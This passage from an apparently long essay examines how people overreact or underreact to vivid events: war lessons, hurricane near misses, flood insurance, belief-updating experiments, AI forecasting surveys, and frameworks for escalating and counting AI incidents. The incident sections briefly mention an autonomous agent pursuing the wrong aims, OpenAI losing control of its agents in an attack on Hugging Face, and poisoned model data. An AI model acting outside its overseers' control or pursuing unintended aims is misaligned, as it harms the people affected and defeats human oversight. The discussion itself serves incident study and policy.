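| Russia and Japan, 1904–05 | Fleets win by concentrating their capital ships | The navy already believed it and saw little of the fighting | Stretched |
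| Spain, 1936–39 | Aircraft can closely support ground troops | The Air Corps was busy with strategic bombing | Ignored |
| Middle East, 1973 | Tanks need other arms, and ground forces need aircraft | The army built it into doctrine over ten years | Sound |
| Middle East, 1973 | Tank units need more combat troops, or more supply troops | The army tried both for several years | Unsettled |

Only one lesson in five counts as clearly sound, but 20% is not a reliable success rate because of how the examples were chosen. Yang picked most of them to illustrate failures. Sterling picked wars that the American services had made a serious effort to study, which leaves out neglected ones such as the Balkan Wars. A fuller list would probably contain more sound lessons and many more ignored ones.

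The table has no row for cases where observers failed to establish what happened, because these often leave no single lesson to judge. Sending more observers sometimes made the problem worse, because their reports conflicted and the important findings were lost among the trivial ones.

### Near misses by hurricanes

It is hard to say whether a general overreacted to a war, because nobody knows the true chance that the next war will be like it. The chance of a hurricane hitting the United States is much better known, because records of landfalls go back to 1850 and show no trend, and one hurricane does not make another more likely in the following years.

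In *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, Dessaint and Matray (2017) tested how company managers reacted to 15 hurricanes between 1989 and 2008, each of which did more than $5 billion of damage. They compared companies headquartered just outside the disaster zone with companies further away. The hurricane had missed the nearby companies by luck, and it had given their managers no new information about the risk.

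The managers acted as though hurricane risk had risen. Nearby companies raised their cash reserves by 1.1 percentage points of total assets compared with distant ones, about $15 million on average. The reserves grew for a year and returned to their old level over the next. At the peak, nearby companies were also 62% more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk in their official filings.

Dessaint and Matray point out that $15 million is about how much a company's market value fell when a hurricane hit it, although the chance of a hit was only 6%. The comparison is a bit unfair to the managers, since a reserve that covers 6% of a loss isn't much use. The later fall in cash to its old level is stronger evidence of a mistake, because the companies should have kept the extra cash if they needed it and not built it up if they didn't. Investors seem to have thought it wasteful, because they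 valued each dollar of these companies' cash less after the storm.

Neither learning about a real danger nor disruption to the regional economy explains the rise in cash reserves well. Managers who had just learned about a real danger would not forget it within two years. If nearby companies had needed cash because the storm disrupted the regional economy, their reserves should have risen every time a hurricane passed close by, but they rose only the first two times. American companies in earthquake zones also raised their reserves after violent earthquakes abroad, which could hardly have disrupted business at home.

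Professional investors overgeneralize too. Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk*, found that fund managers close to a disaster avoided shares in the affected area much more than distant managers did. The nearby managers did not have better information, and the difference faded with time.

These are strong results about overreaction. The company managers calmed down by the third near miss, but strategists have fewer chances to adjust, because a defence ministry may wait decades for a third comparable war.

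### Floods, and whether the earlier level was right

Flood insurance shows a similar rise and fall, but it is less clear whether homeowners overgeneralized. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2014) tracked American communities over 18 years and 643 presidentially declared flood disasters. In flooded communities, the number of insurance policies per person rose by as much as 9%, then slowly declined. After nine years, Gallagher could detect no effect. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for people whose homes have flooded, so the change probably reflects homeowners' beliefs about the risk.

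A homeowner who used all the records would have reacted much less. If a county has had 10 such floods in 50 years, or 20% a year, one more raises the rate only to 11 in 51, or 21.6%. Someone who has lived there for five years and seen one flood also starts at 20%, but another flood raises their figure to 2 in 6, or 33%, and a few dry years quickly bring it back down. Gallagher found that the data best fit a model in which people update sensibly but forget old floods or never knew about them. Insurance take-up also fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers were part of the reason for the decline.

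Purchases also rose in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, by about a third as much as in the flooded community. The increase did not depend on whether the two communities had similar flood histories. This looks like overgeneralization, since viewers responded to the news whether or not the flood was relevant to their own town.

Yet Gallagher does not conclude that people bought too much insurance. Most economists who study flood insurance think Americans buy too little of it, so a rise after a flood may bring them closer to the right amount. The mistake would then be neglecting insurance before the flood and forgetting the risk afterwards, so some writers describe this pattern as underreaction before a disaster.

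Identifying an overreaction therefore requires knowing both the true risk and whether people were doing the right amount beforehand. This applies to governments and companies too. A sudden rise in air defence spending after a drone war elsewhere looks like panic if the old budget was adequate, but like a late correction if it was too small.

### A test that needs only the forecasts

For most questions about war or AI, nobody knows the true risk or the right amount to spend. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test that requires only the probabilities a person gave over time and whether the event happened.

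The idea is that people who keep changing their minds ought to be learning something. If p is the probability someone gives to an event, the test measures two things:

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

movement = the sum of the squared changes in p

Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and falls to zero when the person is sure. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence comes in.

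To prove this, suppose a belief moves from p to p′. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is then (2p − 1)(p − p′). Someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect the next piece of evidence to push p in a particular direction, because anyone who expected that should have changed p already. So p − p′ averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

Suppose an analyst gives a 30% chance that an army will scrap its tanks within five years. After a war with dramatic drone footage, the analyst raises this to 60%, then lowers it to 35% after a careful study of the war. When the five years end, the tanks are still in service, so the probability is zero.

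| Change in belief | Size of change | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | 0.30 | 0.0900 |
| 60% to 35% | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 35% to 0% | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
| Total movement | | 0.2750 |

The analyst's uncertainty fell from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to zero. The movement of 0.275 is about 31% larger than that reduction.

This proves nothing about the analyst, because the rule holds only on average. If a colleague also starts at 30% and hears no news until the deadline, the colleague's estimate will drop to zero seven times in ten, a movement of 0.09, and rise to 100% the other three times, a movement of 0.49. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, as the rule predicts, even though the movement never equals 0.21 in any single case.

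A single series of forecasts can be evidence of overreaction only if it is very unstable. Augenblick and Rabin show that a person who starts at 50% and follows Bayes' rule has less than a 5% chance of movement above 2.69, which would take about eight swings between 20% and 80%. The test normally needs many series, and excess movement on average across them is a sign of overreaction.

Excess movement in beliefs does not prove that people overreact to news, because people who give too little weight to what they knew before also change their beliefs too much. In one simulation, beliefs moved 16% too much when people treated each new piece of evidence as 15% stronger than it was, on a logarithmic scale, and 66% too much when people discounted their earlier beliefs by the same 15%. Underreaction makes beliefs move too little. Because the test takes an average, overreaction in one period can cancel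 out underreaction in another.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much on average. About 64% of the volunteers revised their forecasts too much, and those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Odds on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much during sports matches, and an algorithm's predictions of baseball games moved about 7% too little.

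The forecasters were paid to take part but not rewarded for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better. Still, this is probably the most direct evidence that informed people overreact to world events on average, and the excess is modest. A person could reach 20% by overreacting slightly to everything or badly to a few things, so the figure does not mean that they misread 20% of events.

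Researchers can apply the test to AI forecasters, who leave series of probabilities, but not to the generals of 1914 or the Soviet commission that broke up the tank corps, who left none.

### What happened to forecasts of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) since the summer of 2025. In the first survey, it asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026, starting 13 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

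The results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The averages below cover only people who answered both times.

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

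These are small changes for nine months in which AI advanced a great deal. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% moved down by more than one. The survey can't separate the effect of Mythos from everything else that happened in those months. Augenblick and Rabin's test can't settle whether the changes were too small either, because it needs many changes or a final answer, and the answer won't be known until 2040. The participants had all followed the same news, so their shift is closer to one observation than to hundreds.

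Short-term forecasts are easier to check. The same survey included a question about METR's benchmark for software tasks. Like the AI Security Institute's measure for hacking, its score is the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The best score was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a score of 3.1 hours for Mythos.

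In less than three weeks, the record rose by 84% of the amount that the median expert expected by December. The rise was partly due to a delay in measurement, because Mythos already existed when the survey began but METR had not yet published a score for it. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the forecasts were very probably too low.

The experts appear to have expected the recent trend to continue for the rest of the year and then slow sharply. They expected the length of tasks a model could manage to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, and gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030, three or four years later. Each increase is slightly more than one doubling. These forecasts are median answers to separate questions, so they may not describe any one expert's view.

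*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A year later, a mathematician at Anthropic proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude's help (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, 2026). This is consistent with the forecast, but if the experts thought success equally likely in each year, 60% over 15 years implies only about a 6% chance in the first.

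Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen also disagreed about how soon AI would match the best human forecasters. Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Cowen's forecast was much closer, since a team of the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie with ten professionals on questions from the summer of 2026, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

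All three examples suggest that people expected too little progress. Like the famous wars, they are also selected cases, because a forecast that AI has overtaken makes a better story than one that was about right. It is fairer to score every question in a set written in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall. That result combines all the subjects, so it doesn't show whether either group expected too little progress in AI.

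Some forecasters have made the opposite mistake, at least for a while. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, moved their dates for artificial general intelligence later during 2025. Early in 2026 they moved them earlier again because of Anthropic's rapid progress, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* explains that it is useful to follow individuals, since an average can change merely because different people answered.

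Their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier, although it came out after Mythos. Moving a forecast later and then earlier adds movement without making anyone more certain. The belief test would detect this pattern if many forecasters did it often, but two people who changed direction once could easily have been right to make both revisions.

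## When people overreact, when they underreact, and what helps

Real events differ in too many ways to show why people overreact to some and underreact to others. In a laboratory, experimenters can change one condition at a time and calculate the correct answer.

### Has the world changed, or was that just noise?

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) studied how people decide whether something has changed permanently or has only produced an odd result. In their first experiment, a computer drew balls from a bin of mostly red ones. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. Forty participants at the University of Chicago watched series of ten draws and, after each ball, estimated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the mix of colours in both bins and the chance of a switch, and they earned more for accurate answers.

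A blue ball should count for more when the bins are very different and when switches are common. Suppose the first ball is blue, the chance of a switch was 5%, and the bins are split 60/40, so that 60% of the balls in the blue bin are blue and 40% of those in the red bin. Bayes' rule gives:

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 0.079, a probability of about 7%

With a 50% chance of a switch and bins split 90/10, the same blue ball means much more:

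(0.5 / 0.5) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 9, a probability of 90%

Massey and Wu varied the chance of a switch from 2% to 20%. At 20% with 90/10 bins, the correct answer is 69%. They then estimated which chances and Bayes factors would best explain the answers people gave, and the right-hand column below follows from those estimates.

| What participants were told | True value | Value their answers implied |
|---|---|---|
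| Chance of a switch | 2% | 3.4% |
| Chance of a switch | 5% | 5.8% |
| Chance of a switch | 10% | 7.1% |
| Chance of a switch | 20% | 10% |
| Bayes factor of a blue ball, 60/40 bins | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Bayes factor of a blue ball, 75/25 bins | 3 | 2.8 |
| Bayes factor of a blue ball, 90/10 bins | 9 | 5.6 |

The true chance of a switch rose tenfold, but people behaved as if it had only tripled. On these estimates, a typical participant would say about 11% when the correct answer is 7%, and about 38% when it is 69%. Massey and Wu call this pattern "system neglect". People react mainly to the signal, here the colour of the ball, and too little to the system that produced it.

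System neglect is a claim about where people react more or less, not that they overreact overall. When Massey and Wu measured how far each blue ball moved people's answers, they found underreaction in 11 of the 12 combinations of bins and chances. This measure supports their theory less clearly than the table does. In the noisiest and most stable setting, people typically moved 2.2 percentage points when they should have moved 5.6. In the clearest and least stable setting, they moved 11.6 points when they should have moved 23.1. The shortfall in the second setting was much bigger in points, but slightly smaller as a proportion of the correct move.

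Massey and Wu's second experiment is more convincing. They chose series of six balls for which the correct final answer was nearly the same, even though the settings were very different. With 60/40 bins and a 5% chance of a switch, three red balls followed by three blue ones give a 41% chance that the switch has happened. With 80/20 bins and a 15% chance of a switch, red, red, blue, red, blue, red also gives 41%, though the first series looks far more like a change. People's answers were generally too high when the balls suggested a change but the setting was noisy and stable, and too low in the opposite case. Of the 32 participants, 29 mostly followed this pattern.

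In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have switched to predicting blue once the blue bin became more likely than the red one. In the noisiest and most stable setting, they switched when the blue bin's probability was 11% on average, and in the clearest and least stable one they waited until it was 90%. They also changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have, whereas people giving probabilities had mostly adjusted them too little. One likely reason is that people can raise a probability by a few points but can only change a prediction by switching colours. Governments often face a similar either-or choice, such as whether to cancel a helicopter or keep it.

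Practice helps only a little. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave each of 240 students 20 series in a single setting and told them after each series when the switch had happened. System neglect, the tendency to overreact in stable conditions and underreact in unstable ones, was weaker by the end but still clear. People improved mostly in the settings with 90/10 bins, where the best response to one series also tended to work for the next. The students got immediate, unambiguous feedback, which a general doesn't get from a war. *Demand forecasting behavior* (2011), a laboratory study of sales forecasting, found the same pattern of overreaction and underreaction.

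### Vivid evidence and reliable evidence

Massey and Wu built on *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992), which distinguishes the strength of evidence from its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence looks, and weight is how reliable it is. A glowing letter of recommendation has great strength, but it has little weight if the writer praises everybody.

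Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, and nobody knows which side. The strength of the evidence depends only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. Four heads in five flips is a difference of three, which makes the chance that the coin favours heads 93%. Thirty-two heads in 60 flips is a difference of four, which makes it 97%. Yet people tend to find the five flips more convincing. Similarly, they tend to find film of a drone destroying a tank more convincing than a dull table of thousands of drone flights, even though the table is better evidence.

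Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, explain why people overreact to some news and underreact to other news. People usually know which way news should move their beliefs, but not how far. They adjust by a moderate amount, which is too much for weak news and too little for strong news.

Augenblick and colleagues tested this on 500 people who saw one card from either a green or a purple deck and gave the probability that it came from each. One deck had more diamonds and the other more spades, with the more common suit making up between just over half and about 95% of the deck. Earlier experiments of this kind had rarely used very weak signals and had mostly found underreaction. The middle column below is calculated from the curve they fitted to the answers.

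| Correct probability | Typical answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | Too high |
| 55% | 56% | Too high |
| 64% | 64% | None |
| 75% | 72% | Too low |
| 90% | 83% | Too low |
| 95% | 88% | Too low |

People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as only about two-thirds as informative as they were. An error of one percentage point hardly matters on its own, but small errors can add up. Ten cards pointing the same way, each of which alone would justify moving from 50% to 51%, should together move a belief from 50% to 60%. Someone who made the typical error every time would reach 68%. If weak news points in both directions, most of the errors cancel out, and the person ends up near the right belief after many needless changes of mind.

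The result also holds outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win before and after it scored. The fans overreacted to a basket in the first quarter, when it is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to one in the fourth. Similarly, prices in sports betting and stock options moved too much when the outcome was far off, and too little or about the right amount when it was near. This may help explain why the volunteers who forecast geopolitical events changed their probabilities 20% too much on average, since much daily news about a distant event is also weak evidence.

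The theory assumes that people notice the news and understand what it implies. Someone who ignores small incidents will not overreact to them, and someone who can't tell whether a failed test is good or bad news may hardly react to it.

### Complicated questions

Most of these experiments offered only two possibilities. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, gave 3,856 online participants between two and 11 bags of red and blue balls. A computer picked a bag and drew one ball from it, and participants estimated the probability that the ball came from each bag. They generally underreacted with two bags, as in earlier experiments, but overreacted with three, and the share who overreacted kept growing up to 11 bags.

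Suppose three bags contain 70%, 50% and 30% red balls, and someone picks a bag at random and draws a red ball. The correct probabilities that it came from each bag are 47%, 33% and 20%. Ba and colleagues argue that people focus on the reddest bag, because it best fits the draw, and neglect the one in between. Someone who has just watched a war full of drones may similarly conclude that the tank is finished and overlook less dramatic possibilities, such as that tanks need better air defence.

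People also reacted more strongly when a ball pointed to the bag that was less likely from the start. When it pointed to the more likely bag, nearly 30% of answers moved in the wrong direction. A surprising war may therefore get too much attention and an unsurprising one too little, even if both are equally informative.

Whether people overreact or underreact also depends on what they are estimating. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) found that people who saw the same signals underreacted when they judged the current state but overreacted when they forecast future outcomes. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) found that people who neglect several features of a problem at once can overreact to both weak and strong signals. So people do not always underreact to strong evidence.

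### Near misses

A near miss is ambiguous, because something went wrong but nobody was hurt. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. People rated the manager much more favourably when the mission escaped disaster by luck than when it failed, although the manager's decisions were the same. People who knew about earlier near misses also made riskier choices than people who did not.

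This seems to contradict the case of the company managers who saved more cash after a hurricane just missed them. Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin may explain the difference. People tend to relax if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but become more careful if they see it as one that almost did. The small incidents at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face were much easier to dismiss than a storm that had wrecked the next county.

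An organization can calculate what it should learn from a near miss. Suppose a serious accident requires both an error and a failed check. The organization thinks the chance of an error in any month is either 1% or 10%, and that its check catches either 90% or 50% of errors. In each case, it considers the two possibilities equally likely. The average chance of an error is then 5.5%, and the average chance that the check misses it is 30%, so the estimated risk of an accident is 5.5% × 30%, or about 1.7% a month.

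Then an error occurs and the check catches it. The organization should now trust the check more, and lower its estimate of the chance that the check fails from 30% to 24%. But it should also conclude that errors are more common than it thought, and raise its estimate of the chance of an error from 5.5% to 9.2%. The estimated risk of an accident rises to about 2.2%. With other starting figures it could fall, for instance if the organization already knew exactly how often errors happen. The mistake is to count only the successful check, as American forces might after the near-boarding of the Chinese ship.

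### What the experiments suggest about AI

AI changes quickly, and careful tests of it can be quite informative. If people treat news about AI as they treat coloured balls, they should underreact to a series of good tests and overreact to a single film or viral product. There are examples of both. In 2026, the length of software tasks that AI can do grew much faster than experts had expected. In January 2025, investors sold Nvidia's shares over a training cost that DeepSeek had published a month earlier.

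This is a long extrapolation from laboratory tasks. Massey and Wu's participants knew the chance of a change and the reliability of every signal, but nobody knows either for AI. The bins in the experiment switched only once, while AI keeps changing. The examples are also selected, so they illustrate the prediction without testing it.

The experiments also have mixed implications for AI. AI could develop in many different ways, which would make overreaction more likely, according to Ba and colleagues' results. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that a government might underrate the model it is assessing while exaggerating what next year's will do. Both errors could occur together because officials who assess models and officials who write strategies answer different questions.

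### Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials how to use history, recommended an exercise in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before relying on a past event, officials should write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. Then they should list how the past event resembles the present situation and how it differs.

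In the swine flu scare of 1976, a soldier died of a new flu at an army base in New Jersey, and officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. The government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against a pandemic that never came. A list of the differences between 1918 and 1976 would have included antibiotics, which did not exist in 1918, and the fact that the new virus had not been found spreading beyond the base.

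Such a list might help because, according to Garfinkle's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001), people tend to draw only on the formative events that Jervis described and the latest event that seems similar. People who know more history have more cases to choose from. Garfinkle also recommends appointing someone to argue the opposite view, since a group under pressure may settle on one analogy and stop looking for others.

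The evidence for all this comes from case studies and experience. Neustadt and May did not compare officials who made lists with similar officials who did not. Bernhardi's dismissal of Manchuria also shows that listing differences isn't enough without explaining how each one could change the result.

The exercise takes perhaps an afternoon, so it causes little delay. A bigger problem is that it gives people an easy way to reject unwelcome lessons, because no two events are the same. An air force that doesn't want to escort its bombers can always dismiss evidence from Spain by listing ways that Spain differs from Germany.

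### Deciding in advance

At a meeting about the swine flu plan, the public health expert Russell Alexander asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine rather than give it to everyone straight away. Neustadt and May, like Jervis, wanted officials to settle such questions beforehand. A written answer is harder to reinterpret afterwards, and other people can check whether officials kept to it.

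Li and colleagues suggest two similar remedies, a waiting period before anyone acts on a sign of change and fixed policies that limit how freely managers can react. They tested neither, but their bins make it possible to calculate the effect of waiting.

| Setting | Chance of a change after one blue ball | After two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a switch, 60/40 bins | 7% | 17% |
| 20% chance of a switch, 90/10 bins | 69% | 96% |

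In the first setting, waiting does little harm because a change is still unlikely after two blue balls. In the second, a person who waits is usually late. A rule to act after two warnings would also repeat the error that Massey and Wu found, because it ignores the system that produced the warnings. People following it would act when the chance of a change was 17% in one setting and 96% in the other. A good rule needs a different threshold for each kind of evidence.

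OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking severe alerts is a sensible way to reduce the harm from delay, because a person can check such an alert quickly. A limit that short would be wrong for deciding whether to abolish a tank force, because that decision needs months of study and can usually wait that long.

### Escalation criteria on ten AI incidents

Escalation criteria are rules, set in advance, for deciding which incidents a company must report or a government must act on. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight such criteria, tests them on ten AI incidents and assigns each incident one of three outcomes. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders and whether it can be undone. A few kinds of incident, such as a developer losing control of a model, trigger escalation even if nobody has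 been harmed yet.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate, because countries need to coordinate | State-backed cyber-espionage with AI; mass sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; poisoned model data |
| Alert, to share information or offer help | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an autonomous agent that pursued the wrong aims |
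| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting with AI; a credible warning that nobody passed on |

It is encouraging that a criterion written for near misses covered the exposed database, which had done little harm but could have done a lot. American and European rules would often not cover such a case. According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's AI Act mostly requires that harm has already happened. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, requires a death, an injury or property damage before even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident.

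Both laws also treat each incident separately. At its peak, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but no single image would look like a major incident. Gomez and colleagues therefore group incidents with the same cause, as EU rules for banks already do with computer failures.

Grouping did not fully solve the problem. The deepfake and psychological harm incidents both ended in "escalate", which normally requires severity level 4 out of 5, but Gomez and colleagues report that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm on their numerical scale. The results must have depended partly on the testers' judgement of the combined harm, so another team might have reached different ones.

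The trial was a useful check for blind spots, but it was small, and the people who wrote the criteria also chose the incidents and applied the criteria to them. It hardly measured false alarms, which would have required running the criteria on many ordinary incidents to see how many they escalated. Criteria that catch every serious incident may still be useless if they also escalate a thousand trivial ones a week.

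Thresholds can also miss new kinds of event. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship would probably have gone straight to "discard", because the criteria leave out whatever existing laws exclude, which often includes military uses. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, would probably have triggered immediate escalation, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

Some harms have no single event to report. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that any such harm triggers escalation would always be triggered, and people would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set limit. This would catch a sudden rise, but someone would have to decide how much harm is normal, and people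 may come to accept a slow increase as normal too.

### Counting incidents instead of reading headlines

A count of all AI incidents should be a better guide than the most memorable one, but most such counts come from headlines. The AI Incident Database, a public collection modelled on aviation safety records, relies mainly on press reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed its 962 incidents and found that some had a single report and others as many as 58. Only 48 incidents had a tagged response, such as an acknowledgement from the company responsible. A news story about a chatbot seldom contains enough detail for another company to avoid the same fault, unlike an aviation investigation, which finds out why a plane crashed.

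A rising count of AI incidents is hard to interpret. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible reasons for a rise: the technology has become more dangerous, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention. If incidents double while use triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third, even though the headlines have doubled.

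Health agencies face the same problem in an epidemic, when they have to act without knowing how many people are infected. They often decide which phase the epidemic is in instead of waiting for an exact count. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for each type of AI incident.

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have gone unnoticed |
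| Rare occurrence | Incidents are scattered and very infrequent for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents have settled at a high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them rarer and milder |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and mild, and controls are working |

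Each phase would need different measures, from watching for early signs to compulsory reporting and audits. Incidents can move back a phase if a safeguard stops working.

Abraham and colleagues tried the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven, so the press reports can be checked against those filings. The database had 75 self-driving incidents in more than ten years. More than half of the months had none, and reports arrived 170 days late on average. The researchers concluded that statistical models alone could not reliably identify the phase, and that experts have to combine the models with their own knowledge.

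Deepfakes have no measure of use comparable to miles driven. One estimate is based on how many people had bookmarked deepfake software on GitHub, with less weight given to older bookmarks. This method is ingenious but crude, since a person with a bookmark might make one video or ten thousand.

The need for expert judgement is a weakness. Abraham and colleagues accept that different analysts might draw the lines between phases differently, and experts can be swayed by the same vivid events as everyone else. Phases are also slow to change, and a new kind of accident stays in the first phase until it happens. They also don't entirely replace headlines. Four days after the database's own blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", the Guardian reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues cite this as a reason to make such announcements more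 carefully.

### Independent tests

An independent test can produce better evidence than a chance event, because the testers choose the conditions and publish the failures as well as the successes. But tests take time, and the easiest ones may leave out the conditions that matter most, as the British AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview left out human defenders. A model can also become too capable for a test to measure its limits, as Mythos did.

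The laboratory studies also give reason to expect mixed results. Li and colleagues found that people learned most where signals were reliable, so good tests should gradually improve officials' judgement. But people also underreact most when signals are reliable and the world is changing. A government that pays for better tests may therefore do too little about the results, unless it has decided beforehand how it would respond to each one. British officials had the institute's figures on Mythos and still underestimated the models that followed.
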